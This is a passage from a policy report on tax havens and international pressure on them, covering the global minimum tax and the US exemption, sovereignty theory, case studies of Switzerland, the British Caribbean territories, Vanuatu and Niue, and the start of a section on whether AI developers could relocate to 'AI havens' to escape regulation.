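There is little sign so far that the tax has driven insurers away from Bermuda. International insurers put a record $2.07 billion into the economy in 2025, double the 2023 figure, though the new tax may account for part of the increase, according to an industry survey reported in *Abir members’ contribution to economy hits record $2.07bn* (The Royal Gazette, 2026). The number of exempted companies, which Bermuda registers to do business abroad, fell below 10,000 in late 2025 for the first time in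 at least six years (Kent, 2026, *Exempt company numbers drop as tax kicks in*). Most of these companies are too small to owe the tax. Some large groups may have closed spare subsidiaries to save on paperwork, in which case Bermuda would lose some registration fees but not much profit.

### Windfalls and departures elsewhere

Ireland expects its top-up tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, as The Irish Times reported in *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost…* (2026). The Bahamas has found more than three times as many corporate taxpayers as it forecast (*Corporate income taxpayers triple Gov’ts initial projection*, The Tribune, 2026). In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Guernsey and Jersey expected windfalls too. Charles Parkinson, who leads Guernsey's treasury, told the paper that fewer than 10% of multinationals were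 moving out because of the higher tax. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes the *Financial Times* report and a warning from Vella, at Oxford, that companies will want to see how the rules settle before they move.

Barbados may be an exception. In October 2026 its government expected to lose $115 million in corporate tax revenue as about 27 companies left the island, according to Nation News' *Major reduction in corporate tax revenue expected* (2026). The minimum tax may be one reason, but Barbados had also raised its ordinary rate from between 1% and 5.5% to 9%, and companies close foreign offices for many reasons unrelated to tax.

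The havens' receipts are a poor measure of whether the tax is working, because Bermuda, for example, would collect large sums even if no company had moved any profit out of it. Speck also quotes Andrew Leahey, a tax scholar at Drexel University, who argues that policymakers should ask whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profits.

### What the OECD measured, and what it modelled

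In July 2026 the OECD published measurements of what companies did in 2024, the first year of the minimum tax, and modelled estimates of what the tax will do once companies have fully adjusted.

*MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* compares multinational groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. If the two are otherwise alike, any difference in how their tax rates changed after 2023 is probably due to the minimum tax. Effective rates for groups above the threshold rose by 1 to 2 percentage points relative to those below it, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). The study found no significant fall in investment or employment.

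The OECD used this result to estimate that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue, Leigh Thomas reported for Reuters. This is a large extrapolation, because the method is most reliable for groups near the threshold, while a few hundred much larger groups earn a big share of the profits and may respond differently.

The study also could not show whether companies moved profits out of havens, because a group's overall tax rate rises whether it moves its profit back to France or leaves it in a haven and pays 15% there. And 2024 was an early year to test, since Bermuda, Jersey and Singapore had not yet started their new taxes and the backstop generally began only in 2025.

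The second exercise does cover profit shifting. OECD (2026) compares a world with the tax to an imaginary one without it, and allows for the US exemption. It estimates that:

- profit shifting falls by 22.6% to 44.6%
- effective tax rates in investment hubs rise by 5.5 to 6.9 percentage points
- differences in tax rates between countries shrink by 19% to 25%
- corporate tax revenue rises by 3.2% to 5.4% a year, or $91 billion to $155 billion

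The top of this revenue range is only the bottom of the range that the OECD forecast in 2024. Even on the most favourable estimate, more than half of all profit shifting would continue. The accuracy of these predictions depends on how well the model captures companies' behaviour.

*Global Minimum Tax and Profit Shifting* (2025), a working paper based on Slovak tax records, estimates that 45% of Slovakia's extra revenue, or €53 million, would come from top-up taxes, mostly on profits that companies already report there. The rest would come from the ordinary corporate tax, presumably because companies would move less profit out. Slovakia is not a haven, so this suggests that higher-tax countries can gain even if havens collect their own top-up taxes.

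Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, considers the first year's results a failure. In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, Michel (2026) points out that revenue was about a third of what the OECD projected in 2023, and calculates that a 1.7-percentage-point rise in effective tax rates implies 8% less investment in the long run. His criticism of the forecasts is fair, although they described a mature system and 2024 was its first year. His investment figure is weaker because it applies estimates from other taxes to one that, as he acknowledges, falls mostly on profits from intangibles and largely spares physical assets and payroll.

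### The threat that won the exemption

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump declared that the Biden administration's commitments under the global tax deal had no force in the United States. He also told the Treasury to prepare options for retaliating against countries that taxed American companies unfairly. Congress had never adopted the minimum tax, so the declaration changed no American law, and other governments could still apply their own rules to American companies.

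Republicans objected most to the backstop. If research credits from Congress cut an American company's tax rate at home to 10%, Germany or Japan could use the backstop to charge the company's local subsidiaries for the missing 5 percentage points. A temporary rule protected profits in the United States from the backstop until the end of 2025, so the issue was becoming urgent.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill with a new section 899, which would have raised US taxes on investors and companies from countries with "unfair" taxes, including the backstop and digital services taxes. The rate would have risen by five percentage points a year, up to 20 points above the normal statutory rate. For example, a foreign company that received $10 million in American dividends and paid 15% under a tax treaty, or $1.5 million, would have paid $2 million in the first year and eventually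 $5 million.

The United States had used the same leverage in FATCA to force foreign banks into an American tax system. The leverage works because foreign investors cannot easily do without American shares and bonds. This time the purpose was to keep American companies out of an international tax system. The measure was also risky for the United States, because investors might have sold American assets, and bankers lobbied against it.

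Five weeks after the House vote, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding with the rest of the G7 that would exempt American groups from the income inclusion rule and the backstop. In return, he asked Congress to drop section 899, and it did. The G7 published the deal on 28 June. As with the FATF and OECD lists, the threat was enough to win concessions, and nobody had to pay the section 899 tax.

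The Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026) describes the final package as delivering on the G7's statement and a later G20 request. All 147 members of the wider group of countries approved it on 5 January 2026. They included havens that had complained since 2000 about rules written by large states, and that now approved an exemption for companies from the largest of those states, the United States.

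### What the Side-by-Side package does

For financial years from 1 January 2026, a group can elect to pay no top-up tax under the income inclusion rule or the backstop if its parent is in a country with an approved tax system. To be approved, a country must tax companies' domestic and foreign profits in ways that meet certain conditions. Only the United States qualified in January 2026, according to RSM, an accounting network. A second, narrower exemption covers only a group's profits in its home country, and the OECD expected a "handful" of other countries to apply for it (Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Expects Requests for US-Like Exemption From Global Tax* (2026)).

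Domestic top-up taxes still apply regardless of a group's nationality, so an American group that books profit in Bermuda pays 15% there. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes a renewed commitment to giving these taxes priority as part of what other countries received in exchange for exempting US companies.

The package also protects some tax incentives from the top-up tax, for all groups. Previously, a non-refundable tax credit lowered a company's effective rate and could trigger a top-up tax. Groups can now disregard credits for real spending or production, generally up to 5.5% of the company's local payroll or of the yearly depreciation of its buildings and machines, whichever is higher. A factory with a payroll of €200 million could receive €11 million in credits without owing any more top-up tax, while a subsidiary with a payroll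 of €10 million could receive only €550,000.

This helps countries where companies have real operations far more than those where they exist mainly on paper, and is likely to move competition towards subsidies. EU governments were already moving that way. *The New Face of Corporate Tax Competition* (2025) finds that cuts in EU members' official rates lowered companies' effective rates by 0.9 percentage points, and that changes to what counts as taxable profit lowered them by another 0.6. It predicts that the minimum tax will speed up the second kind of change. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ireland planned further changes to its research credit and its incentives for intellectual property.

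The members will review the effects of the minimum tax by 2029, according to EY (2026).

### How averaging helps American groups

American groups still owe tax on their foreign profits, but to the United States under its own rules. Since 2026 it has taxed most of these profits at 12.6%, less a credit for 90% of the tax the group has paid abroad. The main difference from the global minimum tax is that the group adds all its foreign profits together, so high tax in one country can make up for low tax in another.

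Suppose an American group earns $100 million in Germany, where it pays 30%, and $100 million in a haven with no corporate tax. At 12.6%, the US tax on the $200 million would be $25.2 million before credits. The credit for German tax is worth up to $27 million, so the group would owe the United States nothing. A French group with the same profits would owe about $15 million on the haven profit.

The table shows who taxes the American group's $100 million of haven profit, leaving aside some details of the credit.

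| American group's other foreign profit | Haven charges nothing | Haven charges 15% |
|---|---|---|
| None | United States collects $12.6m | Haven collects $15m |
| $100m in Germany, taxed at 30% | Nobody collects anything | Haven collects $15m |

In the first case, the haven's tax costs the group only $2.4 million, because most of the $15 million would otherwise have gone to the US Treasury. In the second case, it costs the full $15 million. A group with plenty of spare credits has a good reason to move its profit from Bermuda to the Cayman Islands, which has no such tax. The minimum tax was supposed to remove the advantage of being the last haven to hold out, but the exemption restores it for these groups.

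A haven that already has the tax still has good reasons to keep it. For example, a haven might host $100 million of profit from a French group and $100 million from an American one. If it keeps the tax, it collects $15 million from the French group and another $15 million if the American group stays. If it repeals the tax, it collects nothing, and France collects the French group's $15 million instead. Repeal would make sense only if the American group's jobs and fees were worth more than the lost revenue.

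Bermuda is in a fairly strong position to keep its tax because several of its biggest insurers have their parent company on the island. The exemption does not cover them, and other countries could use the backstop to tax them if Bermuda stopped doing so. A haven that depends mostly on American subsidiaries has much more to lose by keeping the tax. Nobody has yet measured how many American groups have moved, because the exemption began only in 2026.

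### Was the deal worth it?

Announcing the package, Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, said that it "enhances tax certainty, reduces complexity, and protects tax bases" (OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*). Its defenders can also argue that without a deal, section 899 might have become law, and other governments would have had to choose between giving up the backstop and exposing their companies to American taxes. Sarson, in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*, argues that the tax has survived. More than 60 countries and territories had put it into effect by July 2026, and havens were still collecting their own top-up taxes from American groups.

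Michel adds that the United States had taxed its companies' low-taxed foreign profits since 2017, well before other countries did. In the OECD's data for 2024, leaving out American groups increased the measured effect of the minimum tax, which suggests that it changed their tax bills less than those of other groups. Michel concludes that exempting them did little harm. The evidence for this is weak, because temporary reliefs also reduced what American groups owed that year and most havens had not yet begun to collect the tax. The 2024 data therefore cannot show what American groups would have paid under the full system.

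Critics reply that the deal exempts some of the world's most powerful companies and costs other governments billions in revenue, according to the tax news service Regfollower. Their strongest argument is probably about competition, since the French group in the example pays $15 million more tax than its American rival on the same profits in the same two countries. European companies are likely to ask for equal treatment, and the easiest way for their governments to provide it would be to weaken the minimum tax. Some companies are already restructuring to avoid the tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026).

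The 2029 review may not help the critics much, because the countries decide by consensus and the United States can block any change. A future Congress could also revive section 899.

Some governments and campaigners want to move international tax negotiations to the United Nations, where poorer countries have more votes. A tax convention is being drafted there, although the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. The Tax Justice Network estimates that such a treaty could bring governments almost $400 billion in lost tax (Reddy, 2026, *New study shows proposed UN tax convention could see countries recover nearly…*). The group also found that the places with the most to gain from curbing profit shifting, such as the EU and Britain, are among the most opposed. A majority could adopt a convention without their support, but it would bind only the states that ratify it, and many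 of the largest multinationals have their headquarters in the countries that object.

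## What havens kept of their sovereignty and what the pressure cost them

Formally, the havens chose their reforms. Nauru's parliament changed its banking laws, Bermuda's government introduced a profits tax, and havens joined in approving the exemption for American companies. Large states call this cooperation and many havens call it coercion, and which word fits depends partly on how one defines sovereignty.

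### Sovereignty as something to sell

The political economist Ronen Palan treats sovereignty as something that havens sell. A state has the exclusive right to write law for its territory, and a haven uses that right to write law for people who live elsewhere. His *History of tax havens* traces the technique to New Jersey in the 1880s. A New York lawyer persuaded the governor to raise money by taxing corporations headquartered there, and loose company law drew them in. Delaware soon copied the idea, and the poor Swiss canton of Zug followed in the 1920s.

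A foreigner who buys a Vanuatu company gets a legal person that courts and banks in London will recognise, even if the company does nothing in Vanuatu. The company is worth money only because of that recognition. Palan (2002), in *Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty*, therefore attributes the trade less to rising taxes than to a contradiction between separate national laws and an increasingly integrated world market.

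If Palan is right, a haven needs other states to accept its right to make its own laws and to let their residents use those laws. Large states can withdraw that permission from their residents while still accepting the haven's right to legislate. Palan's account also suggests that a government that loses one product will look for another way to sell its legal rights.

### Legal status, control and consent

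The political scientist Stephen Krasner separates four things that people call sovereignty. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, defines them roughly as follows:

- **International legal sovereignty:** other states recognise the country and can make treaties with it.
- **Vattelian sovereignty,** named after an eighteenth-century jurist: no outside authority decides how the country is governed.
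- **Domestic sovereignty:** the government has authority at home and can make its rules work.
- **Interdependence sovereignty:** the government can control what crosses its borders.

A state can have one of these without the others. EU members, for example, used their treaty-making power to accept a court that can overrule them. Krasner (2013), in *Recognition: organized hypocrisy once again*, adds that some states have given up autonomy in exchange for recognition. The major powers recognised Greece and other successors of the Ottoman Empire only on condition that these states protected minorities.

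Krasner also distinguishes a contract from coercion. A government offered a contract can refuse and carry on as before, whereas under coercion stronger states first make carrying on worse. Suppose a haven earns $10 million a year from secret accounts. Large states threaten sanctions that would cut this to $2 million, and offer a deal that leaves it with $5 million. The haven signs because $5 million is more than $2 million, so the deal looks like a contract even though it was coerced.

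The tax scholar Tsilly Dagan similarly argues in *GLoBE* (2023) that a country's agreement to the minimum tax does not prove that the country benefits from it. The OECD controlled the agenda, and the tax's design encourages countries to join and discourages them from leaving. Dagan warns that this could lock in the present rules even if someone proposes better ones. Some African countries were already on a grey list because they had not committed to the OECD's wider group or its standards by the end of 2019.

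It is hard to say when such pressure makes a country's consent unfree. Van Ganzen (2025), in *Dynamism and democracy*, finds that poor countries' limited choices in tax treaties resemble what contract theory calls coercion, but that the theory offers no satisfactory test of whether a country agreed voluntarily. The main difficulty is deciding what a haven was entitled to before the pressure began. Vanuatu has no right to a bank account in New York, so a large state that restricts its own banks can say that it is only using its own sovereignty. *The Tax Cartel*, published by the International Center for Law and Economics, an American think tank, disagrees, arguing that blacklists and minimum taxes move authority from national governments to institutions that are less accountable to voters.

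The large states' defence is strongest when their measures affect only the haven trade, as when they refuse a tax deduction for fees paid to a shell company. It is much weaker when a haven's refusal to comply would also cut off farmers and migrants' families. A practical test of a haven's freedom is therefore how much refusing would have harmed the whole country.

| Haven | Main demand | Conceded | Refused or kept |
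|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Names of foreign account holders | Automatic exchange since 2018 | Bank secrecy for residents |
| Cayman Islands, British Virgin Islands | Public registers of company owners | Access for people with a "legitimate interest" | Unrestricted access refused; no tax on most companies' profits |
| Vanuatu | Laws against laundering, and real business activity | New laws and account data | No income tax |
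| Niue | An end to offshore banks and anonymous companies | Closed both trades | Support from New Zealand |

### Switzerland

Switzerland belongs to both FATF and the OECD, so it had a say in the rules and could abstain from the OECD's 1998 report without being punished. When other governments demanded the names of account holders after 2008, Switzerland first offered them tax revenue instead. Under treaties with Britain and Austria that took effect in 2013, Swiss banks taxed customers' accounts and sent the proceeds abroad without naming the customers. Germany signed a similar treaty, but its upper house rejected it. Such treaties had little future once the G20 backed automatic exchange of account information.

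American prosecutors did more to change Swiss minds than any list of havens. Wegelin, the country's oldest private bank, pleaded guilty in January 2013 to helping Americans evade tax, and closed. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty the next year and agreed to pay about $2.6 billion. About 80 other banks paid more than $1.3 billion in total to avoid prosecution. The number of banks in Switzerland fell from about 320 in 2010 to about 235 in 2022, although low interest rates and mergers also contributed.

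Switzerland kept bank secrecy for its own residents. A Zurich bank reports a French resident's account to France, but it does not automatically report a Swiss resident's account to the Swiss tax office. The government had planned to give tax investigators more access to residents' accounts. Opponents collected signatures for a constitutional amendment to protect bank secrecy, and withdrew it in 2018 after the government and parliament had abandoned the plan.

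Swiss banks also kept most of their foreign business. They still manage well over $2 trillion for customers abroad, even though Asian centres have become stronger competitors. Customers evidently paid for a stable currency, reliable courts and experienced bankers as well as secrecy.

The prosecutions were coercion in Krasner's sense, because they made it much more expensive for Switzerland to carry on as before. But Switzerland had years to bargain and was rich enough to absorb the fines. Although it lost control over what its banks told foreign authorities, it could still decide what they told Swiss officials.

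### The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands

Neither territory is independent, and Britain can legislate for both by an order that needs no local vote. It did so in 1991 to abolish the death penalty for murder in its Caribbean territories, and again in 2000 to legalise homosexual acts. In 2018 the British Parliament passed a law requiring ministers to draft an order by the end of 2020 that would impose a public register of company owners on any overseas territory without one.

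Ministers published a draft order but gave the territories until the end of 2023 instead of imposing it. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that letting the general public search ownership registers interfered too much with privacy. The ruling did not bind the territories, but it helped their argument against public registers. The territories offered access only to people who could show a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating financial crime.

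In November 2024 the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands promised to provide such access by June 2025. Cayman opened its system in early 2025. The British Virgin Islands missed the deadline and postponed access until 2026. Both systems fall short of what Parliament asked for in 2018, because an applicant must justify the search.

Cayman responded much faster to bodies that have no authority over it. The EU put it on its tax blacklist in February 2020 and removed it that October, after Cayman passed a law regulating private investment funds. FATF grey-listed Cayman from February 2021 to October 2023. The European Commission then concluded that Cayman no longer had strategic weaknesses and dropped it from its own money-laundering list, as Business Now reported. The Commission added the British Virgin Islands to that list in December 2025, six months after FATF grey-listed them (Regulation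 Tomorrow's *Commission updates list of high risk countries* (2025)).

London has the strongest legal power over the British havens but not the most influence, partly because using that power would be expensive. If a public register drove companies out of the British Virgin Islands, the territory could lose much of the 61% of government revenue that financial services bring in, and Britain might have to make up the difference. British ministers also prefer not to overrule elected governments on matters those governments normally run. The EU and FATF can apply pressure without facing either problem.

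The territories support Krasner's claim that legal status and control are separate. They fit Palan's account less well, because part of what they sell is British. Customers get a legal system based on English law, with a final appeal to judges in London. About 30,000 investment funds are registered in Cayman. The British Virgin Islands still have about 375,000 registered companies, down from more than 450,000 around 2010.

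### Vanuatu

Vanuatu's haven laws date from 1970–71, when Britain and France jointly governed the islands as the New Hebrides. The country became independent in 1980. Palan quotes Jason Sharman's description of Pacific havens copying one another's laws and competing for business that often earned "only the thinnest of margins". Vanuatu therefore had less business to protect than Switzerland did, and less money to spend on protecting it.

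FATF grey-listed Vanuatu in February 2016. Its parliament passed a package of laws against money laundering, and FATF removed the country in June 2018. The EU had put Vanuatu on its own money-laundering list in 2016 but did not remove it when FATF did.

In February 2019 the Commission proposed removing Vanuatu, along with Bosnia and Herzegovina, Guyana, Laos and Uganda, according to questions and answers reproduced by EUbusiness. But member governments voted down the new list that March, so Vanuatu stayed on the old one. In 2020 the Commission removed Bosnia, Guyana and Laos, but not Vanuatu.

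Vanuatu was still on the EU's high-risk list in December 2026, eight and a half years after FATF cleared it. That month the Commission removed Monaco, about five weeks after FATF had done so, and four other countries, as The Brussels Times' *EU revises high-risk countries list, adding Iraq while removing Algeria* (2026) reports. The United Arab Emirates waited only about sixteen months after FATF cleared it in February 2024, even though the European Parliament had blocked its removal and so held up the whole update, as Agence Europe's *European Commission updates list of high-risk EU countries* explains.

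In principle, the Commission can defend the difference because its criteria are wider than FATF's. But in 2019 it judged, under those wider criteria, that Vanuatu could come off its list. *Big EU's Strange Obsession with Tiny Vanuatu*, an opinion piece in The European Conservative, presents the case as persecution. Neglect seems at least as likely, since nobody in Brussels has much to gain from reopening the file of a country with about 330,000 people.

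Vanuatu has been on the EU's separate tax list since 2019 because, the EU says, companies can book profits there without real activity. Vanuatu has no income tax and dropped a plan to introduce one. It was free to make that choice, because a low-tax country can satisfy the EU without an income tax, as Cayman has done.

Vanuatu also found something else to sell, as Palan's theory predicts. It sold citizenship to foreigners, whose new passports let them visit most of Europe without a visa. The EU suspended visa-free travel for holders of recent Vanuatu passports in 2022, extended the suspension to all holders, including ordinary citizens, in 2023 and made it permanent in December 2024.

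Of the four cases, Vanuatu best supports the view that consent under threat of exclusion is not free. It changed its laws to escape exclusion, but part of the exclusion continued. Branan Karae, who heads its financial regulator, says foreign banks find it difficult to serve local needs, even though farming and tourism have done well (PINA's *Blacklisting squeeze hits Vanuatu families and businesses, the regulator VFSC warns* (2026)). A regulator has an obvious interest in blaming the lists, but neither industry is connected to shell companies.

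### Niue

Niue is a coral island with about 1,800 people. It governs itself in free association with New Zealand, and its people are New Zealand citizens. In 1994 it passed a law for offshore companies and gave the exclusive right to register them to Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm later exposed by the Panama Papers. Journalists have reported that by 2001 the firm was paying $1.6 million a year towards a government budget of about $2 million.

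FATF put Niue on its first blacklist in June 2000. The next year, two large American banks stopped sending dollars there. Niue ended its offshore bank licences, and FATF removed it from the list in October 2002. The government later decided not to renew the company registration business and closed the register in 2006. Mossack Fonseca steered its clients to Samoa, so part of the trade moved there.

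Niue could leave because it had New Zealand's support. New Zealand law makes economic and administrative help to Niue a continuing responsibility, and any islander can move to Auckland to work. Vanuatu is fully independent and has no such guarantee. The less independent state thus had the easier exit, which is hard to explain if a country's choices come from its legal status.

Niue still sells some of its legal rights. It registers foreign ships under its flag through a registry run from Singapore, and its name appears on collectors' coins that show film characters. These trades fit Palan's account well, since foreign pressure had made one use of Niue's sovereignty too expensive and the government found others that large states objected to less.

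### What the pressure cost

Some of the harm comes from being on a list, and would end if the country came off. The rest comes from the standards themselves, or from the way regulators punish banks, and also affects countries that were never listed.

Havens lost correspondent bank accounts mostly for reasons other than FATF listing. *International Financial Regulation and Disruptions to International Trade* (Morse 2019) reports that in a 2015 World Bank survey, 75% of large global banks said they had cut back correspondent relationships, and 60% of local banks reported a decline. In Belize, which was not on FATF's lists at the time, only two of nine banks still had full correspondent services by the spring of 2016. FATF has listed only two Pacific island states since 2011, Papua New Guinea and Vanuatu, so listing cannot explain most of the region's 60% loss of correspondent relationships.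 The better explanation is that the business was too small to justify the risk of fines as large as the $1.9 billion that the British bank HSBC paid in the United States in 2012.

Trade suffers when these accounts close. Suppose a farmer in Vanuatu sells $100,000 of cocoa to a new buyer in Europe. The farmer doesn't want to ship the cocoa before being paid, and the buyer doesn't want to pay before it ships. The buyer's bank can issue a letter of credit, a promise to pay once it receives proof of shipment, and the farmer's bank may lend money against that promise. For this to work, the two banks need a relationship with each other or with a third bank that deals with both.

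In the abstract of the 2019 draft, Morse estimates this effect as an average fall of 40.9% in the exports of countries whose accounts banks are most likely to close, using FATF's lists to identify them. The introduction gives 53% for the year after a listing. Morse found the fall only where foreign firms face a high risk of broken contracts, which is where traders most need a bank's guarantee.

That pattern supports the explanation, but the size is hard to believe. The highest estimate of lost capital inflows is 7.6% of quarterly GDP, and some studies find no loss. A listing that halved exports should be obvious in almost any country's trade figures. Countries with weak courts also tend to have other problems that could reduce exports at the same time. The draft is good evidence of how the harm happens, but not of its size.

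Families pay higher fees on remittances. Sending $200 to a Pacific island has typically cost around 9%, compared with a world average of about 6.5%, a difference of about $5. In Tonga, where remittances are worth roughly 40% of GDP, an extra 2.5% on all of them would cost about 1% of GDP a year. Not all of that is due to financial rules, because small and remote markets would be expensive anyway.

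FATF's forty recommendations apply to every country, but the staff and laws they require weigh most on the smallest states. If a minimum system of investigators, bank supervisors and lawyers cost $1 million a year, that would be about one cent per person in Germany, $3 in Vanuatu and more than $550 in Niue. The real cost varies, and small states can share some of the work, but a financial intelligence unit has a minimum size, however small the country. Officials drafting laws against money laundering also can't spend that time on schools or hospitals.

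Listing itself adds further costs. European banks, lawyers and accountants must make extra checks on transactions involving Vanuatu while it is on the EU's money-laundering list, and being on the EU's tax list bars it from an EU development fund. The EU could end these costs without weakening any standard, so they are the hardest to defend.

Lost haven fees are a different kind of cost, because the pressure was meant to reduce that trade. The number of offshore banks in Vanuatu fell from several dozen to fewer than ten after it required them to have a real presence in the country. A government may fairly ask for help replacing such income, but its claim on other states is weaker when it has lost fees for hiding criminals' money than when its farmers need letters of credit. Some havens have also gained from the pressure, as Bermuda did when it began to collect the minimum tax.

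### Who has a vote

Switzerland, Luxembourg, Singapore and Hong Kong are all full members of FATF, where members decide by consensus. Vanuatu, Niue and the British Virgin Islands take part only through regional bodies. FATF has begun to invite a few non-members as guests, who can speak but cannot block a decision. The Cayman Islands was among the first, in 2024.

Havens are formally equal members of the OECD's wider group on tax, where all 147 members must agree. But Christians (2015), in *Sovereignty Taxation and Social Contract*, argues that networks of experts, especially around the OECD, are gradually redefining how taxation relates to sovereignty. If so, whoever writes the first draft holds some of the power. *Developing Countries Role in International Tax Cooperation* (2024) also notes that powerful countries threaten countermeasures to back some international tax standards, so a small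 state that votes against a standard may still face them.

Large states had a reason to avoid a wider forum. William Wechsler, a former US official, explained in 2002 that in the UN General Assembly, countries with weak financial rules would easily have outvoted those that wanted strong ones. The worry was fair, since Nauru's vote there counts as much as Germany's, but it also implies that most governments had not agreed to the rules.

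The UN is negotiating a framework convention on tax. The General Assembly approved the terms for the negotiations in December 2024 by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. Britain and the United States voted against. The negotiators were still working on the text in 2026 and are due to submit it to the General Assembly in 2027. If they cannot reach consensus, they can decide by majority vote.

Not all havens would gain a voice from this. Vanuatu has a seat at the UN, but the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands depend on Britain to represent them, and Niue is not a UN member. The majority may also be unfriendly to havens. Many African governments pushed for the convention because multinationals shift profits out of their countries, often through havens. They might write stricter rules than the OECD did, though Vanuatu would have voted on them.

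## AI havens and the proposals to prevent them, 2023 to 2026

When Niue closed its company register, part of the trade moved to Samoa, because registering companies takes little more than a law and a few agents. An AI developer has more to move: a registered company, computers to train its models, computers to run them for users, and researchers. These can all be in different countries, and each needs something different from its host country.

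Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, imagines a firm that wants to use AI to sell election misinformation, which its home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda runs a model licensed from an Irish firm, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Nussbaum bases this prediction on offshore finance and shipping, and gives no example of a firm that has done it.

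### What a host country has to provide

An AI developer can already register a company in the British Virgin Islands, but registration alone does little to help it avoid regulation. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company has its legal seat. If a developer moves its seat to Bermuda but keeps its staff and data centres in California, California can still regulate what they do there.

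Training a model takes much more. Developers measure a training run by the number of calculations its chips carry out, known as floating-point operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. The table applies the same speed and price to other tasks.

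| Task | H100 chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download | 1 | $31,000 |
| Train gpt-oss-120B in three months | 640 | $20 million |
| Reach the EU's threshold for "systemic risk" (10²⁵ operations) in three months | 1,280 | $40 million |
| Reach California's threshold for a "frontier" model (10²⁶ operations) in three months | 12,800 | $400 million |

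With cooling and other equipment, 12,800 of these chips would draw roughly 18 megawatts, probably more than all of Vanuatu's power stations supply on average. The largest training runs need even more power, so a small island financial haven could not host one, but Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could.

But the barrier is falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year. If that continues, a model that takes 12,800 chips to train today would take about 470 in three years.

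Running a trained model takes much less computing power than training one. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that firms and states around the world could use even the most advanced systems if they obtained the trained models. A trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it. A service with millions of users still needs thousands of chips, but a criminal group that wants one unrestricted copy does not. A developer that keeps its models secret has a reason not to run them in a haven, because it would have to send the file there and trust the haven to protect it.

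A haven might need to attract only a few hundred researchers, with visas, housing and good salaries. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They also quote David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI laboratory and would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Researchers could also work remotely from their home countries, but their own governments could still regulate them there.

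### Chinese laboratories and rented chips

The clearest case of AI work moving to avoid a rule is the response to US export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese laboratories partly avoided the controls by renting the same chips in data centres abroad while their engineers stayed in China. One of these laboratories, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

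A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau administers American export controls, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before.

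Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two requirements that affect data centres abroad:

- Advanced chips need a US licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo.
- Advanced chips also need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because the US government thinks they might be diverted from there. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report the sale.

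The rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese, much as the Common Reporting Standard requires a bank to identify the owner of a passive company. The licences for the five countries are closer to FATF's grey list, since both treat a whole country as risky. But exporters are legally required to follow the American rule, whereas banks can decide how to respond to the grey list.

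The Chinese laboratories were avoiding a hardware restriction rather than seeking looser safety rules, but their case shows that a developer can train models in a country where it has no researchers.

### Few developers have moved, and few rules bind them

There is little evidence that AI companies have moved to escape safety rules. When Italy's privacy regulator objected to ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI cut off Italian users for about a month. That May its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. The company behind the AI agent Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, but reportedly to gain access to American investors and chips.

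Developers have also had few strict rules to escape. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer. It examines 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. These documents contained 382 provisions on assessing serious risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or reporting serious incidents, but only 85 of the provisions (22%) were in binding law.

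Ten of the twenty had no binding rule of their own:

- France and Germany have none at home, but EU law binds companies there.
- Chile, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland have no binding law that reaches general-purpose AI.
- The United Arab Emirates appears to be the tenth, because its only binding rules are those of a financial free zone in Dubai.

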